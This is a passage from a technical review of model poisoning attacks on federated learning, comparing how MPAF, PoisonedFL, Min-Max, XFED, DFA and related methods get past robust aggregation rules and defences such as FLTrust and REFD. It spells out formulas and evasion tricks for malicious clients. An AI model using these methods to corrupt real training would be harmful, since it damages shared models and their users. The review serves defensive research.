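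If the attacker can't see honest updates, it substitutes the updates its compromised clients would have sent without the attack. It estimates s as the sign of their average. Against the trimmed mean, it estimates the smallest honest value as three to four standard deviations below the mean of these substitute updates.

Fang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and the server used all 100 updates in every round. In an additional test, the server selected a random subset of the clients. They report that the attack becomes effective once more than 10% to 15% of clients are malicious. They justify such a share by saying that an attacker can inject many fake clients, but fake clients would have no honest data for the estimate.

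The attack also depends on knowing the server's aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues tailored malicious updates to one rule and tested them against others, using a simple classifier on MNIST and estimates of the honest clients' updates. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Attack fitted to | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 56 | 3 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 13 | 7 |

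### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks for an attacker who doesn't know the rule. Since most robust rules penalise distance from the other updates, the attacker keeps the malicious update within the distances that already occur among honest ones. In Min-Max, its distance from any benign update may not exceed the largest distance between two benign updates:

$$\max_i \lVert \Delta' - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,k} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_k \rVert$$

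Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta' - \Delta_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_k \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_k \rVert^2$$

The second condition means that a Min-Sum update can be no further from the benign average than the most distant benign update is. This is because the sum of squared distances from any point to a set of updates equals a constant plus the number of updates times the squared distance from that point to their average. In the one-parameter example, the attacker could send 0.4, the smallest honest value, under either attack.

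In a real model, Min-Max usually allows a larger deviation. This makes it more effective against the trimmed mean, where some of the deviation reaches the aggregate. Min-Sum is more effective against Krum and Bulyan, which more readily reject distant updates. To find γ, the attacker starts with a large value and adjusts it in steps, halving the step size each time.

The direction p matters as much as the distance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried the opposite of the average benign update, the negative of its signs, and the negative of each parameter's standard deviation. With an attack fitted to Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 36.8 points using the standard deviations, 16.3 using the signs and 14.2 using the opposite update. On MNIST with Krum, the opposite update improved accuracy by 4.7 points. The attacker can find out which direction works best by simulating the attack first.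 An attacker with 20 compromised clients, for example, would simulate a small system with 20 honest clients and 4 malicious ones. An attacker with one or two compromised phones has too little data for this.

Most of the tests used 50, 80 or 100 clients, depending on the dataset, and selected all of them in every round. For FEMNIST, the server selected 60 of 3,400 clients per round. By default, 20% of clients were malicious, or 680 people's devices for FEMNIST. When the attacker knew the benign updates and the server used the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, Min-Max reduced accuracy by 41.6 points, compared with 33.5 for Min-Sum, 22.8 for *A Little Is Enough* and 15.8 for the Fang attack. A version fitted to the trimmed mean reduced it by 45.8 points.

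The comparison may be unfair to the Fang attack on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe that attack as starting from the average benign update, but Fang and colleagues start from the global model the client received. Fang and colleagues also tried starting from the honest model that Krum would have chosen, and found this less effective.

### Projected gradient ascent

In projected gradient ascent, which Shejwalkar and colleagues introduced in *Back to the Drawing Board*, the attacker gets the direction from data instead of from other clients' updates. Ordinary training changes the model to reduce its loss on a batch of examples B. The attacker reverses the sign so that the loss grows:

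$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla L(\theta; B)$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. The attacker sets θ to the global model w that a selected client has received.
2. It repeats the calculation above, with step size α, on correctly labelled examples from its compromised clients.
3. It subtracts w from the result to get an update, and shortens this update if it is longer than τ, the average length of the benign updates available to it.
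4. It multiplies the update by different values of γ, runs the server's aggregation rule on each version together with those benign updates, and keeps the version that moves the aggregate furthest from the benign average.

The direction here depends on how the current model responds to actual examples, unlike in the Fang attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues also allow a wider search for γ, so an attacker can fit the attack to any rule by inserting that rule in the last step.

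The attacker can skip the search for γ, and needs no benign updates, in two cases. Against plain averaging, it multiplies the update by an enormous number such as 10^20. Against norm bounding with a known threshold, it scales the update so that its norm equals the threshold.

### Estimating honest updates from compromised clients

The attacks use different parts of the same information.

| Attack | What the attacker needs from benign updates | Does it need the rule? |
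|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | Mean and standard deviation of each parameter | No |
| Fang, against Krum | Sign of the average, and the individual updates to test λ | Yes |
| Fang, against trimmed mean or median | Sign of the average, smallest and largest values | Yes |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | Average, and distances between updates | No |
| Projected gradient ascent | Average length, and the updates to test γ | Yes |

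Encryption hides honest clients' updates, so a realistic attacker has to estimate them using data from the phones it has compromised. If it copies all of that data to one computer, it needs only one compromised phone to be selected. That phone sends the global model to the computer, which trains it on each phone's data separately. The quality of the estimate then depends on the total number of compromised clients, not on m. With f = 0.01%, that is 100 clients in a population of a million, but only one in a population of 10,000. In Mouri and colleagues' scenario, malware acts independently on each phone, so each copy can use only the data on its own phone.

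#### Few compromised clients

An attacker who estimates the average update from k clients has a typical error of σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation across clients, so a quarter as many clients doubles the error. This matters a great deal for the Fang attack, which relies on the sign of each parameter's average update. That average is often close to zero compared with the differences between clients, so a small error can reverse its sign. If the true average is 0.2σ above zero and the updates are normally distributed, the attacker guesses the sign correctly 58% of the time with one client, 67% with five, 81% with 20 and 98% with 100.

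Fang and colleagues measured this for the trimmed mean on MNIST. The attacker estimated the direction correctly for 72% of parameters when the system had 50 clients and for 76% when it had 100. The attacker had compromised 20% of clients, so these estimates came from 10 and 20 clients, respectively.

The spread is even harder to estimate, because a single client provides neither a standard deviation nor a distance between two clients' updates. The attacker could split one phone's data into several parts and train on each, but the resulting updates would show variation within one person's data rather than between people.

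#### Varied data

Compromising more clients doesn't help the attacker if those clients' data resemble each other but not everyone else's. In the example with 11 clients, suppose the four compromised clients would honestly have sent 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, perhaps because malware spread mainly in one country. The attacker estimates a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.16, and sends 0.84 instead of 1.36. The median falls by 0.16 instead of rising by 0.36. Baruch and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that every worker's data come from the same distribution, which is reasonable when one organisation divides its data among its own computers but not when each phone holds one person's data.

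The table gives the accuracy loss, in percentage points, that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured for their attack fitted to each aggregation rule, both when the attacker knows the benign updates and when it estimates them from the malicious clients' data. They divided CIFAR-10 at random, so the clients' data were alike, whereas each FEMNIST client has one person's handwriting.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, estimated | FEMNIST, known | FEMNIST, estimated |
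|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.0 | 2.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 36.8 | 35.3 | 78.8 | 57.1 |
| Bulyan | 45.6 | 34.6 | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.8 | 45.0 | 24.3 | 20.1 |
| Median | 40.9 | 39.1 | 30.2 | 18.2 |

Knowing the honest updates made little difference on CIFAR-10, except against Bulyan, but a large difference on FEMNIST against Krum, Multi-Krum and the median. Krum is especially sensitive because it picks a single update, so the attacker has to place its own update precisely. Small differences in the table mean little because each figure averages only three runs.

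Varied data can also help the attacker, because a robust rule has to tolerate larger deviations when honest updates are further apart. Fang et al. and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr both found that attacks on most rules did more damage when clients' data were less alike, even when the attacker had to estimate the honest updates. In those tests, the attacker could base its estimates on a fifth of all clients.

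Even a perfect estimate of the honest clients' updates covers only one round. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises all three earlier attacks because their malicious clients act consistently within a round but not across rounds, which weakens the attacks against defences.

### Whether to assume an all-knowing attacker

None of these papers claims that attackers will normally see every honest update. Fang and colleagues say that the full-knowledge assumption has limited applicability in practice, and they use it to find an upper bound on the damage. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr add that the assumption lets an operator test how robust its aggregation rule is.

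Testing a rule against an attacker with full knowledge is sound. An attacker who knows more can still send anything that a less informed attacker could, so a rule that withstands the best attack with full knowledge also withstands every attack with less knowledge, as long as the attacker controls no more clients. The operator therefore doesn't have to predict what an attacker might find out.

But this applies only to the best possible attack, and an experiment tests a particular one. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests on Purchase with the trimmed mean, Min-Max caused a loss of 16.9 points when the attacker knew the benign updates and 26.8 when it estimated them. They attribute such reversals to chance differences between runs. Whatever the cause, a rule judged acceptable because it lost only 16.9 points to the attacker with full knowledge would have done worse against the supposedly weaker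 one.

Mathematical guarantees cover every attack, but only when their assumptions hold. Krum and Bulyan were presented as resilient even to an all-knowing attacker, but the attack in *A Little Is Enough* still damaged models that used them. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers suspected that the guarantees fail because honest updates vary more than the guarantees assume, and wondered whether showing that defences don't work outside their assumptions was a tautology. The result is still useful to someone choosing a defence, because it shows that ordinary training can violate those assumptions.

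An attack that succeeds only when the attacker sees every honest update reveals a weakness in the aggregation rule but doesn't show that a deployed system is at risk. For example, the attack on Krum with FEMNIST reduced accuracy by 30 points when the attacker saw the honest updates, but by only 2.9 points when the attacker had to estimate them. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue more broadly that worst-case analysis of untargeted attacks has led to conclusions that don't apply to production systems.

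Most of the attacks in the table still worked without full knowledge, so the assumption about honest updates often matters less than the share of clients the attacker controls. The two assumptions are connected, because an attacker with 20% of clients can learn most of what it needs from them, while an attacker with only a handful cannot. A paper that presents one of these attacks as a practical danger should therefore report results for the version with estimated updates, along with the number of compromised clients that supplied data for the estimate.

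## Attacks that use only the global model or a single device's data

The attacks on robust rules described so far require the attacker to know how much honest updates vary. Fake clients and phones infected by independent malware give the attacker too little data to measure this. Several other attacks instead build a malicious update from the global model, with or without one device's data.

### Why random noise and reversed training are weak

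Cao and Gong compared their own attack with two simpler ones. In the random attack, a fake client draws a random number for each parameter and multiplies it by a large factor. In the history attack, it reverses the global model's last change and scales it by λ, sending −λ(w_t − w_{t−1}). Against plain averaging, either attack could reduce the model to random guessing with ten fake clients alongside 1,000 genuine ones. Against the trimmed mean on the Purchase dataset, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy by at most 4 points.

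The trimmed mean limits how far an attacker can shift each parameter in one round, so serious damage has to build up over many rounds. Random shifts mostly cancel out. After 100 equal steps in random directions, a model is typically only about 10 steps from where it started, compared with 100 if every step went in the same direction. The history attack also undoes its own shifts, because it pushes each parameter against the last change in the global model. If it lowers a parameter in one round, it pushes that parameter up in the next.

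Cao and Gong only suspected that cancellation was the cause, but later results support this explanation. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, ran the random attack with 240 fake clients and 1,200 genuine ones (f = 16.7%). They tested it against norm bounding, which shortens long updates but rejects none, so the noise still reached the global model. The attack lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on each of five datasets.

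Rules that accept or reject whole updates reject most models with random weights. When Huang and colleagues submitted such models, only 2.62% got past Multi-Krum on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and 6.57% on CIFAR-10. Bulyan accepted 3.27% on Fashion-MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. Honest clients all start a round from the same global model, so a random model is far from all of theirs.

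### MPAF

Cao and Gong's own attack, MPAF, pulls the global model towards a fixed destination. Before training, the attacker chooses a base model w′ with the same architecture as the global model but very low accuracy, such as one with random parameters. Every selected fake client then sends

$$\Delta' = \lambda(w' - w_t)$$

The difference w′ − w_t points from the current global model to the base model, and λ makes the update large. If a parameter is 2 in the base model and 5 in the global model, the fake clients send −3λ for it. They keep sending negative values until the global model's parameter falls below 2.

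With plain averaging, the default factor of λ = 10^6 makes the global model useless by moving it far past the base model w′. In the MNIST setting, with 100 fake clients among 1,100 and a server learning rate of 0.01, a single round would move the global model about 900 times its distance to w′.

With the trimmed mean, the size of the fake updates hardly matters, which explains why Cao and Gong found that raising λ above 1 made almost no difference. Suppose all 100 fake values for a parameter lie below the 1,000 honest ones. The rule discards the 100 lowest values, which are fake, and the 100 highest, which are honest. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the average of the remaining 900 is about 0.2 standard deviations too low. This error is small in one round, but it is always towards the base model.

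On Purchase with the trimmed mean, MPAF lowered accuracy by 32 points with 100 fake clients (f = 9.1%) and by 49 points with 250 (f = 20%). The server selected all clients in every round by default, so the fake clients took part in every round. Xie and colleagues measured a loss of only 27 points for the same dataset and rule when the server selected 10% of clients per round, although their f of 16.7% was higher than in the 100-client test.

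Cao and Gong also combined the trimmed mean with norm bounding on Fashion-MNIST. A lower threshold reduced the damage from the attack, but it shortened honest updates too, so the model learned less. At the best threshold, accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% for a model trained without the attack or the norm bound.

Several defences do stop MPAF. In Xie and colleagues' tests on five datasets, it cost at most 2 points of accuracy under Multi-Krum and under three more elaborate methods:

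- FLTrust requires a small, clean dataset on the server. The server trains on it to get a reference update and favours client updates that point in a similar direction.
- FLAME groups the clients' models by direction and discards groups that look malicious.
- FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, removes them and trains the model again.

A filter can easily recognise an update that is a million times as long as the distance between two models. An attacker could use λ = 1 against the trimmed mean with little loss of effect, but the update would still be as long as the distance from the global model to a random model, which is probably much further than an honest client moves in one round.

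### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues measured the share of entries in a malicious update that changed sign from one round to the next on MNIST with the trimmed mean. For MPAF, the share was always above 35%. For the Fang attack, it was about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds but above 40% in roughly the last 1,500, and the model regained its accuracy. MPAF inevitably reverses some signs because it pushes back any parameter that overshoots its value in the base model. PoisonedFL, their own attack, doesn't aim for a particular model, so it can push each parameter in the same direction throughout training.

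At the start, the attacker draws a random list s with an entry of +1 or −1 for each parameter, and all fake clients use this list throughout. The choice of list hardly matters, since a large move in almost any random direction ruins a trained model. On CIFAR-10 with norm bounding, the error rate was between 88.9% and 90% for each of six different lists.

#### Setting the strength of the update

The attacker sets the size of the update from past global models. If G = w_t − w_{t−1} is the last change in the global model, each fake client sends

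$$\Delta' = c\,\lVert G\rVert\; v \odot s$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor c determines how long the update is compared with G. The vector v has length 1 and no negative entries, and it divides that length among the parameters. To calculate v, the attacker

1. rescales its own previous update to the length of G,
2. subtracts it from G to get a rough estimate of what honest clients contributed, and
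3. removes the minus signs and rescales the result to length 1.

For example, a model might have two parameters, with s = (+1, −1), G = (3, 4) and a previous malicious update of (8, −6). G has length 5, so the attacker rescales the previous update to (4, −3). Subtracting this from G leaves (−1, 7), which gives v = (0.14, 0.99). With c = 8, the new update has length 40 and is (5.7, −39.6). Its signs are the same as before, but nearly all of its length now comes from the second parameter, which honest clients seem to be changing most.

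The attacker can also use the global model to check whether the server is accepting its updates. It compares the signs of the model's total change over the last 50 rounds with s. If the server had rejected every malicious update, about half of the signs would match by chance. In a model with a million parameters, 50.12% matching signs is enough to conclude, at the 1% significance level, that the attack is having an effect. If fewer signs match, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7. The attacker starts with c = 8 and never lowers it below 0.5.

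#### Results and possible defences

Xie and colleagues used 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients, selected 10% of them per round and trained for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points for two of their five datasets. Negative numbers mean accuracy was slightly higher with the attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, MPAF | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL | Purchase, MPAF | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
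|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | 55.0 | 55.0 | 17.8 | 62.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 33.1 | 55.3 | 26.7 | 45.5 |
| Median | 26.6 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 53.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.0 | 55.3 | 1.0 | 62.5 |
| FLTrust | −0.8 | 54.0 | 2.0 | 45.8 |
| FLAME | −0.5 | 42.6 | −0.3 | 15.8 |

A loss of 55 points on CIFAR-10 reduces the model's accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes. On Purchase, PoisonedFL also did more damage than Min-Max under all six defences, even though Min-Max had access to every honest update. FLDetector failed completely because it flags inconsistent clients, and these fake clients are more consistent than honest ones. With 60 fake clients (f = 4.8%), PoisonedFL still broke every defence tested on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

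The version of Multi-Krum in these tests kept more updates than the original allows. It kept as many as there were honest clients, which would be about 120 of the 144 updates in an average round with 24 fake clients. The original condition allows at most 93. On Purchase, about 32% of the malicious updates got past this version, and a stricter one might have stopped more.

Xie and colleagues also tested defences designed specifically against PoisonedFL. Shrinking the model's total change at the end of training helped somewhat, but the error rate stayed high because the change was still in the wrong direction. Another defence counted how often each client's updates changed sign and flagged clients with unusually few changes. It reliably detected the fake clients, but once they reversed the signs of about 8% of their entries at random and made those entries tiny, it detected none and the model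 still did no better than random guessing. A third defence flagged clients with nearly identical updates, but the fake clients evaded it by adding enough random noise to the size of each entry.

Counting sign changes requires a client to take part in consecutive rounds, and FLDetector's detection phase used all clients in each of 300 rounds. In a large population, most phones contribute once or never, so the server would have no such history.

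### DFA-R and DFA-G

In *Fabricated Flips*, Huang and colleagues use the global model to create training data for fake clients. The fake clients train on these data, so their updates resemble ordinary training updates more closely than noise does. The attack has two versions, DFA-R and DFA-G.

In DFA-R, the attacker passes an image of random pixels through a small filter and adjusts the filter until the global model gives every class about the same probability (10% each with ten classes). In DFA-G, the attacker picks one class at the start, such as "shirt", and trains an image generator to produce images that the global model does not classify as shirts. In both versions, the attacker gives all the images the same randomly chosen label and trains the global model on them. DFA-G therefore amounts to label flipping with generated images. The attacker needs only about 50 images per round, as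 many as an honest client had in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

#### The distance term

To get past filters, the attacker adds a distance term to the loss that it minimises during this training:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \lVert w - w_t\rVert - \lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert$$

Here w is the model the attacker is training. Huang and colleagues intend the term to keep the malicious update about as long as the last change in the global model. However, the length of that change doesn't depend on w, so subtracting it doesn't affect which w minimises the loss. As written, the term only keeps w close to the current global model, and the attacker would get the same result without knowing w_{t−1}. The attacker would need w_{t−1} only if it used the length of the last change as a limit on the length of the update.

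On Fashion-MNIST, the term still raised the share of DFA-R updates that passed Multi-Krum from 42% to 70%, and the relative accuracy loss doubled from 18% to 36%.

#### Results

Huang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and selected 10 per round. The data varied moderately between clients. The table gives relative losses in per cent, next to those for a version of Min-Max that had access to the honest updates. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

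| Dataset | Rule | Min-Max | DFA-R | DFA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Multi-Krum | 18 | 36 | 22 |
| | Bulyan | 31 | 14 | 27 |
| | Trimmed mean | 54 | 73 | 37 |
| | Median | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 44 | 51 | 51 |
| | Bulyan | 58 | 56 | 57 |
| | Trimmed mean | 75 | 71 | 75 |
| | Median | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| SVHN | Multi-Krum | 67 | 30 | 69 |
| | Bulyan | 77 | 78 | 50 |
| | Trimmed mean | 51 | 51 | 52 |
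| | Median | 50 | 21 | 24 |

At least one of the two versions beat Min-Max in nine of the twelve cases. But an attacker who doesn't know the defence can't tell which version will do better, and each version alone beat Min-Max in only six or seven cases.

These losses include any accuracy lost to the defence itself, because Huang and colleagues measure them against the accuracy of plain averaging without an attack (82% on Fashion-MNIST, 50% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on SVHN). They note that the median performs poorly on CIFAR-10 even without an attack when clients' data vary, so malicious clients did not cause all of the 50% loss there. However, they use the highest accuracy the attacked model reached at any time, which may understate the damage to the final model.

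The setting also favours the attacker, because about 11% of rounds contain more malicious clients than Krum can tolerate.

The benefit of the carefully designed images depends on the task. When the attacker left the DFA-R filter at its random starting values, the relative loss on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean fell from 73% to 37%. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at 71%, so training on meaningless pictures with a false label worked just as well there. All these tests used image classifiers. Huang and colleagues suggest ways to generate text instead, but the results don't show whether the attack would work on a keyboard model.

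#### Recovering realistic data from the global model

An attacker without data can also use the global model to imitate honest clients' data, and then run attacks from the previous section that normally require compromised clients. Xie and colleagues reconstructed images from the global models of the first 40 rounds, before any attack, and gave 50 of them to each fake client. On Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, the Fang attack then reduced accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 12.6 when the attacker knew all honest updates. Min-Max reduced it by 4.4 points, compared with 8.3. The method needs a long series of early global models, and Xie and colleagues chose simple datasets that are easy to reconstruct.

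### REFD, a defence against data-free attacks

Huang and colleagues designed a defence, REFD, around the weaknesses of their own attacks. A DFA-G model tends to predict one class too often, and a DFA-R model tends to be unsure about everything. The server can detect both by running each submitted model on a reference dataset with the same number of examples from every class. It calculates

$$B = \frac{1}{\text{std}(A)}, \qquad D = \frac{2BV}{B+V}$$

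A lists how many examples the model assigned to each class, so B is high if the predictions are balanced, and the server sets B to 1 if they are perfectly balanced. V is the average probability that the model gives to its chosen class. The server rejects the models with the lowest scores D and averages the rest.

Suppose there are 100 reference images in ten classes. An honest model assigns 9 images to each of five classes and 11 to each of the other five, so the standard deviation and B are both 1. If its average confidence V is 0.8, it scores 0.89. A model that assigns 55 images to one class and 5 to each of the others has a standard deviation of 15, and even with a confidence of 0.9 it scores only 0.12. A balanced model with a confidence of 0.2 scores 0.33.

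Because B depends on counts, it shrinks as the reference set grows. With 10,000 images, an honest model's class totals might have a standard deviation of 50, which makes B 0.02. Changing the confidence from 0.8 to 0.2 then lowers the score only from 0.039 to 0.036. An operator with a large reference set should use proportions instead of counts or change the formula's weighting, or low confidence will hardly affect the score.

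On Fashion-MNIST with highly varied client data, accuracy with REFD was above 70% under DFA-R and close to 75% under DFA-G, compared with about 40% for Bulyan. On CIFAR-10 with varied data, accuracy was at least twice as high with REFD as with Bulyan. When all clients had similar data, REFD made little difference on Fashion-MNIST because Bulyan already worked. REFD was less effective than other defences against Min-Max, which doesn't noticeably change balance or confidence, so Huang and colleagues recommend combining REFD with other methods.

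The server rejected two of the ten models in each round because an average of two were malicious. Roughly 32% of rounds had more than two malicious models, so at least one must have remained in each of those rounds.

The main obstacle is the reference dataset. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between using 1,000 and 10,000 images, but the images must be correctly labelled and cover all classes equally. This is feasible for pictures of clothes but much harder for the rare-disease study, where the organisers may have no patient data of their own. REFD also needs every client's individual model, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

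### XFED

The fake clients in the attacks above can share everything the attacker learns. XFED, the attack that Mouri and colleagues propose for malware on ordinary phones, uses only what each phone has. The phone first trains the global model honestly on its owner's data. If φ is the result, it sends

$$\varphi' = \varphi + \mu\psi, \qquad \psi = -\frac{\varphi}{\lVert\varphi\rVert}$$

where ψ is the harmful direction and μ is how far to move in it. A variant replaces φ in ψ with its signs, but it usually did less damage.

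To choose μ, the phone records every change from one global model to the next. For each parameter, it takes the median of these changes and adds λ times their median absolute deviation, which is the median of their distances from that median. The length of the resulting vector is μ. Suppose a model with one parameter has changed by 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10. The median is 3 and the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 7, so the median absolute deviation is 1. With λ = 4, the value used in the tests, μ is 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. A single extreme change, such as the 10, has little influence. The method assumes that, once training has settled, honest clients' models differ from each other about as much as successive global models do.

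#### Results

The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious.

| Defence | XFED | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 26.1 | 20.5 | 8.9 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 21.9 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| FLAME | 67.5 | 28.4 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 6.1 |

XFED did the most damage in most of the comparisons, but PoisonedFL and the Fang attack (34.6 points) both did more against the median here. Most of the experiments used 100 or fewer clients with similar data and, as in cross-silo learning, had every client take part in every round. These conditions are far from the scenario of infected phones, although Mouri and colleagues also ran a test with 50,000 clients.

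XFED's advantage over these attacks is less certain because some of the comparison figures may be copying errors. The losses for Min-Max on Fashion-MNIST under averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum (7.59, 7.82, 7.19 and 9.34 points) also appear in another experiment's results, where the model's accuracy before the attack was different. Several figures for the Fang attack and *A Little Is Enough* recur in the same way.

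FLTrust was the only defence that withstood XFED in all of the main experiments, keeping the loss of accuracy below 9 points. Its reference data are stored on the server but don't have to come from clients, as Google's server-trained keyboard model shows. This answers Mouri and colleagues' objection that federated learning forbids the server from storing client data.

Results for PoisonedFL also conflict. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues report a loss of 54 points under FLTrust and 55 under Multi-Krum, whereas Mouri and colleagues report 6 and 3.5. Training time may explain part of the difference, because PoisonedFL relies on small shifts adding up, and Mouri and colleagues ran it for about 250 rounds, compared with 10,000 in the study by Xie and colleagues. Until someone tests both set-ups with the same code, a threat model shouldn't assume that FLTrust is either broken or safe against PoisonedFL.

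#### Whether a plan made in advance is coordination

Mouri and colleagues call an attack non-collusive if malicious clients share no information with each other or with a central controller while they create their updates. Their formal definition does not count prior knowledge, such as code installed with the malware, as shared information, so all infected phones can have the same goal, the same formula for ψ and the same λ.

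The phones are coordinated, since one person planned what each would do. The plan doesn't require any messages during the attack, which makes the attack harder to detect. But the phones aren't statistically independent, so a defence that looks for similar updates may still find them.

How similar the updates are depends on what φ means. Mouri and colleagues call it an update but define it as the whole trained model. In that case, ψ pulls every parameter towards zero, and the phones selected in a round pull in almost the same direction because the server sends them all the same global model. If φ is the difference from the global model, each phone reverses its own honest update, and the directions vary as much as people's data do. Anyone reproducing the attack needs to check which definition the code uses.

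By the same definition, MPAF is also non-collusive. An attacker could build the base model and λ into the malware, so each phone would need only the current global model. The idea of agreeing on a direction beforehand is older than XFED, though Mouri and colleagues describe XFED as the first attack of its kind. XFED adds a way for a phone to choose a less conspicuous distance without seeing anyone else's update.

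### How often each attack needs the global model

The papers describe all of these attackers as having little knowledge, but some of them need a long, unbroken series of global models.

| Attack | Global models needed | Other requirements | Effect of missing rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAF | Current | A base model chosen in advance | The formula still works, but the pull is interrupted |
| PoisonedFL | Current, previous and one from about 50 rounds ago | Its own previous update and a fixed list of signs | Unreliable strength and feedback |
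| DFA-R and DFA-G | Current (and previous, if it limits the distance) | Computing power to create images | Little effect on creating an update |
| XFED | Current and a series of earlier ones, all on one phone | The phone's own data | No basis for choosing μ |

When the attacker controls fake clients, any one that is selected can pass the global model to the rest. In Xie and colleagues' default setting, an average round includes 24 fake clients, so the attacker almost never misses a round. If the server selected only 1% of the clients (about 14), the attacker would still miss only about 8% of rounds. But with f = 0.01% and 50 clients per round, the attacker sees the model so rarely that PoisonedFL could not usefully estimate the last change or tell whether its updates were getting through. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the server sends each global model to all clients.

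Mouri and colleagues also assume that the server sends every global model to all clients, and XFED depends on this assumption even more. An infected phone can't get a missing model from another phone, because XFED rules out communication between them. A large f doesn't help, since the attack depends on how often the server selects the same device. In their test with 50,000 clients and 500 selected per round, the chance that a particular phone is selected in two given consecutive rounds is 1 in 10,000. In the Japanese Gboard training, most infected phones would never have received two models to compare.

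## Testing attacks with realistic numbers of clients

In the main tests of most attacks described so far, 9% or more of the clients were malicious, far above the proposed ceilings of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks at those ceilings, with at least 1,000 clients and random selection. They concluded that cross-device federated learning is highly robust even with plain averaging, and that norm bounding is enough to protect it. Their measurements support the claim about norm bounding much better than the one about plain averaging.

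### How the experiments worked

Companies keep their federated datasets private, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used public ones. They created 34,000 clients from FEMNIST, which contains handwriting from 3,400 people, by dividing each person's images into ten uneven parts. These clients had about 20 examples each on average, compared with 50 for CIFAR-10 and 37 for Purchase. The server selected only 25 or 50 clients per round. None of the datasets contains text, so the results are only indirect evidence about a keyboard model.

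The experiments covered the two threat models that the paper considers realistic: one-off data poisoning without access to the global model, and model poisoning throughout training with access to it. The paper's text and its table of threat models assign the labels T4 and T5 to these in opposite ways, so citations are clearer if they describe the threat models in words.

For data poisoning, the attacker pools the compromised clients' data, changes the labels and adds random noise to create more examples. One version replaces each label with a fixed alternative. In the other, the attacker trains its own model and gives each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. The second version did less damage on FEMNIST when the attacker's model had a different architecture from the global model, which is likely for an attacker with only unmodified phones.

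More mislabelled data produces a longer update with a higher loss, which helps the attacker against averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum rejects such updates, so against it the attacker uses only between half and three times as much data as an average client.

The model poisoning experiments included earlier attacks and a new one, projected gradient ascent. Against plain averaging, all of these attacks amount to sending an enormous update in a harmful direction.

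### Losses at each malicious share

The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points. Where it shows two figures for FEMNIST, the first comes from the paper's results section and the second from its introduction.

| Malicious share f | Attack | Aggregation rule | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Model poisoning | Average | FEMNIST 2 or 10, CIFAR-10 3.7, Purchase 9.0 |
| 0.1% | Data poisoning | Average | FEMNIST 5 or 2, CIFAR-10 1.5, Purchase 0.1 |
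| Up to the two ceilings | Both | Norm bounding, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum | At most 1 |
| 1% | Both | Norm bounding, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum | Below 1 in most settings |
| 0.1%, over 5,000 rounds | Model poisoning | Norm bounding | Below 5 |
| 0.1%, over 5,000 rounds | Model poisoning | Trimmed mean, Multi-Krum | None |

The robust rules prevented nearly all the damage even with 1% of clients compromised, which is 100 times the maximum for model poisoning. With 10% compromised, attacks on FEMNIST did more damage to the trimmed mean than to norm bounding, and on CIFAR-10 the two rules performed about equally. In theory, the trimmed mean should withstand up to 25% of clients being compromised.

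Norm bounding also takes much less computation. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients, whereas norm bounding needs only the length of each update. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore question whether production systems need the more elaborate rules.

The tests may overstate how well the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum work if the simulated server knew m. The trimmed mean would then have discarded nothing in rounds without an attacker, making it identical to the average. That would explain why the two rules reached exactly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. A real server wouldn't know m, so it would have to trim in every round. Norm bounding doesn't use m, so its results aren't affected.

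### Problems with the results for plain averaging

#### Conflicting figures

According to the introduction, model poisoning with 0.01% of clients compromised lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by 10 points, from 83.4% to 73.4%. The results section gives a loss of about 2 points for the same share. For data poisoning with 0.1% of clients compromised, the introduction gives a loss of 2 points and the results section about 5, so swapping the introduction's two figures would not make the sections agree.

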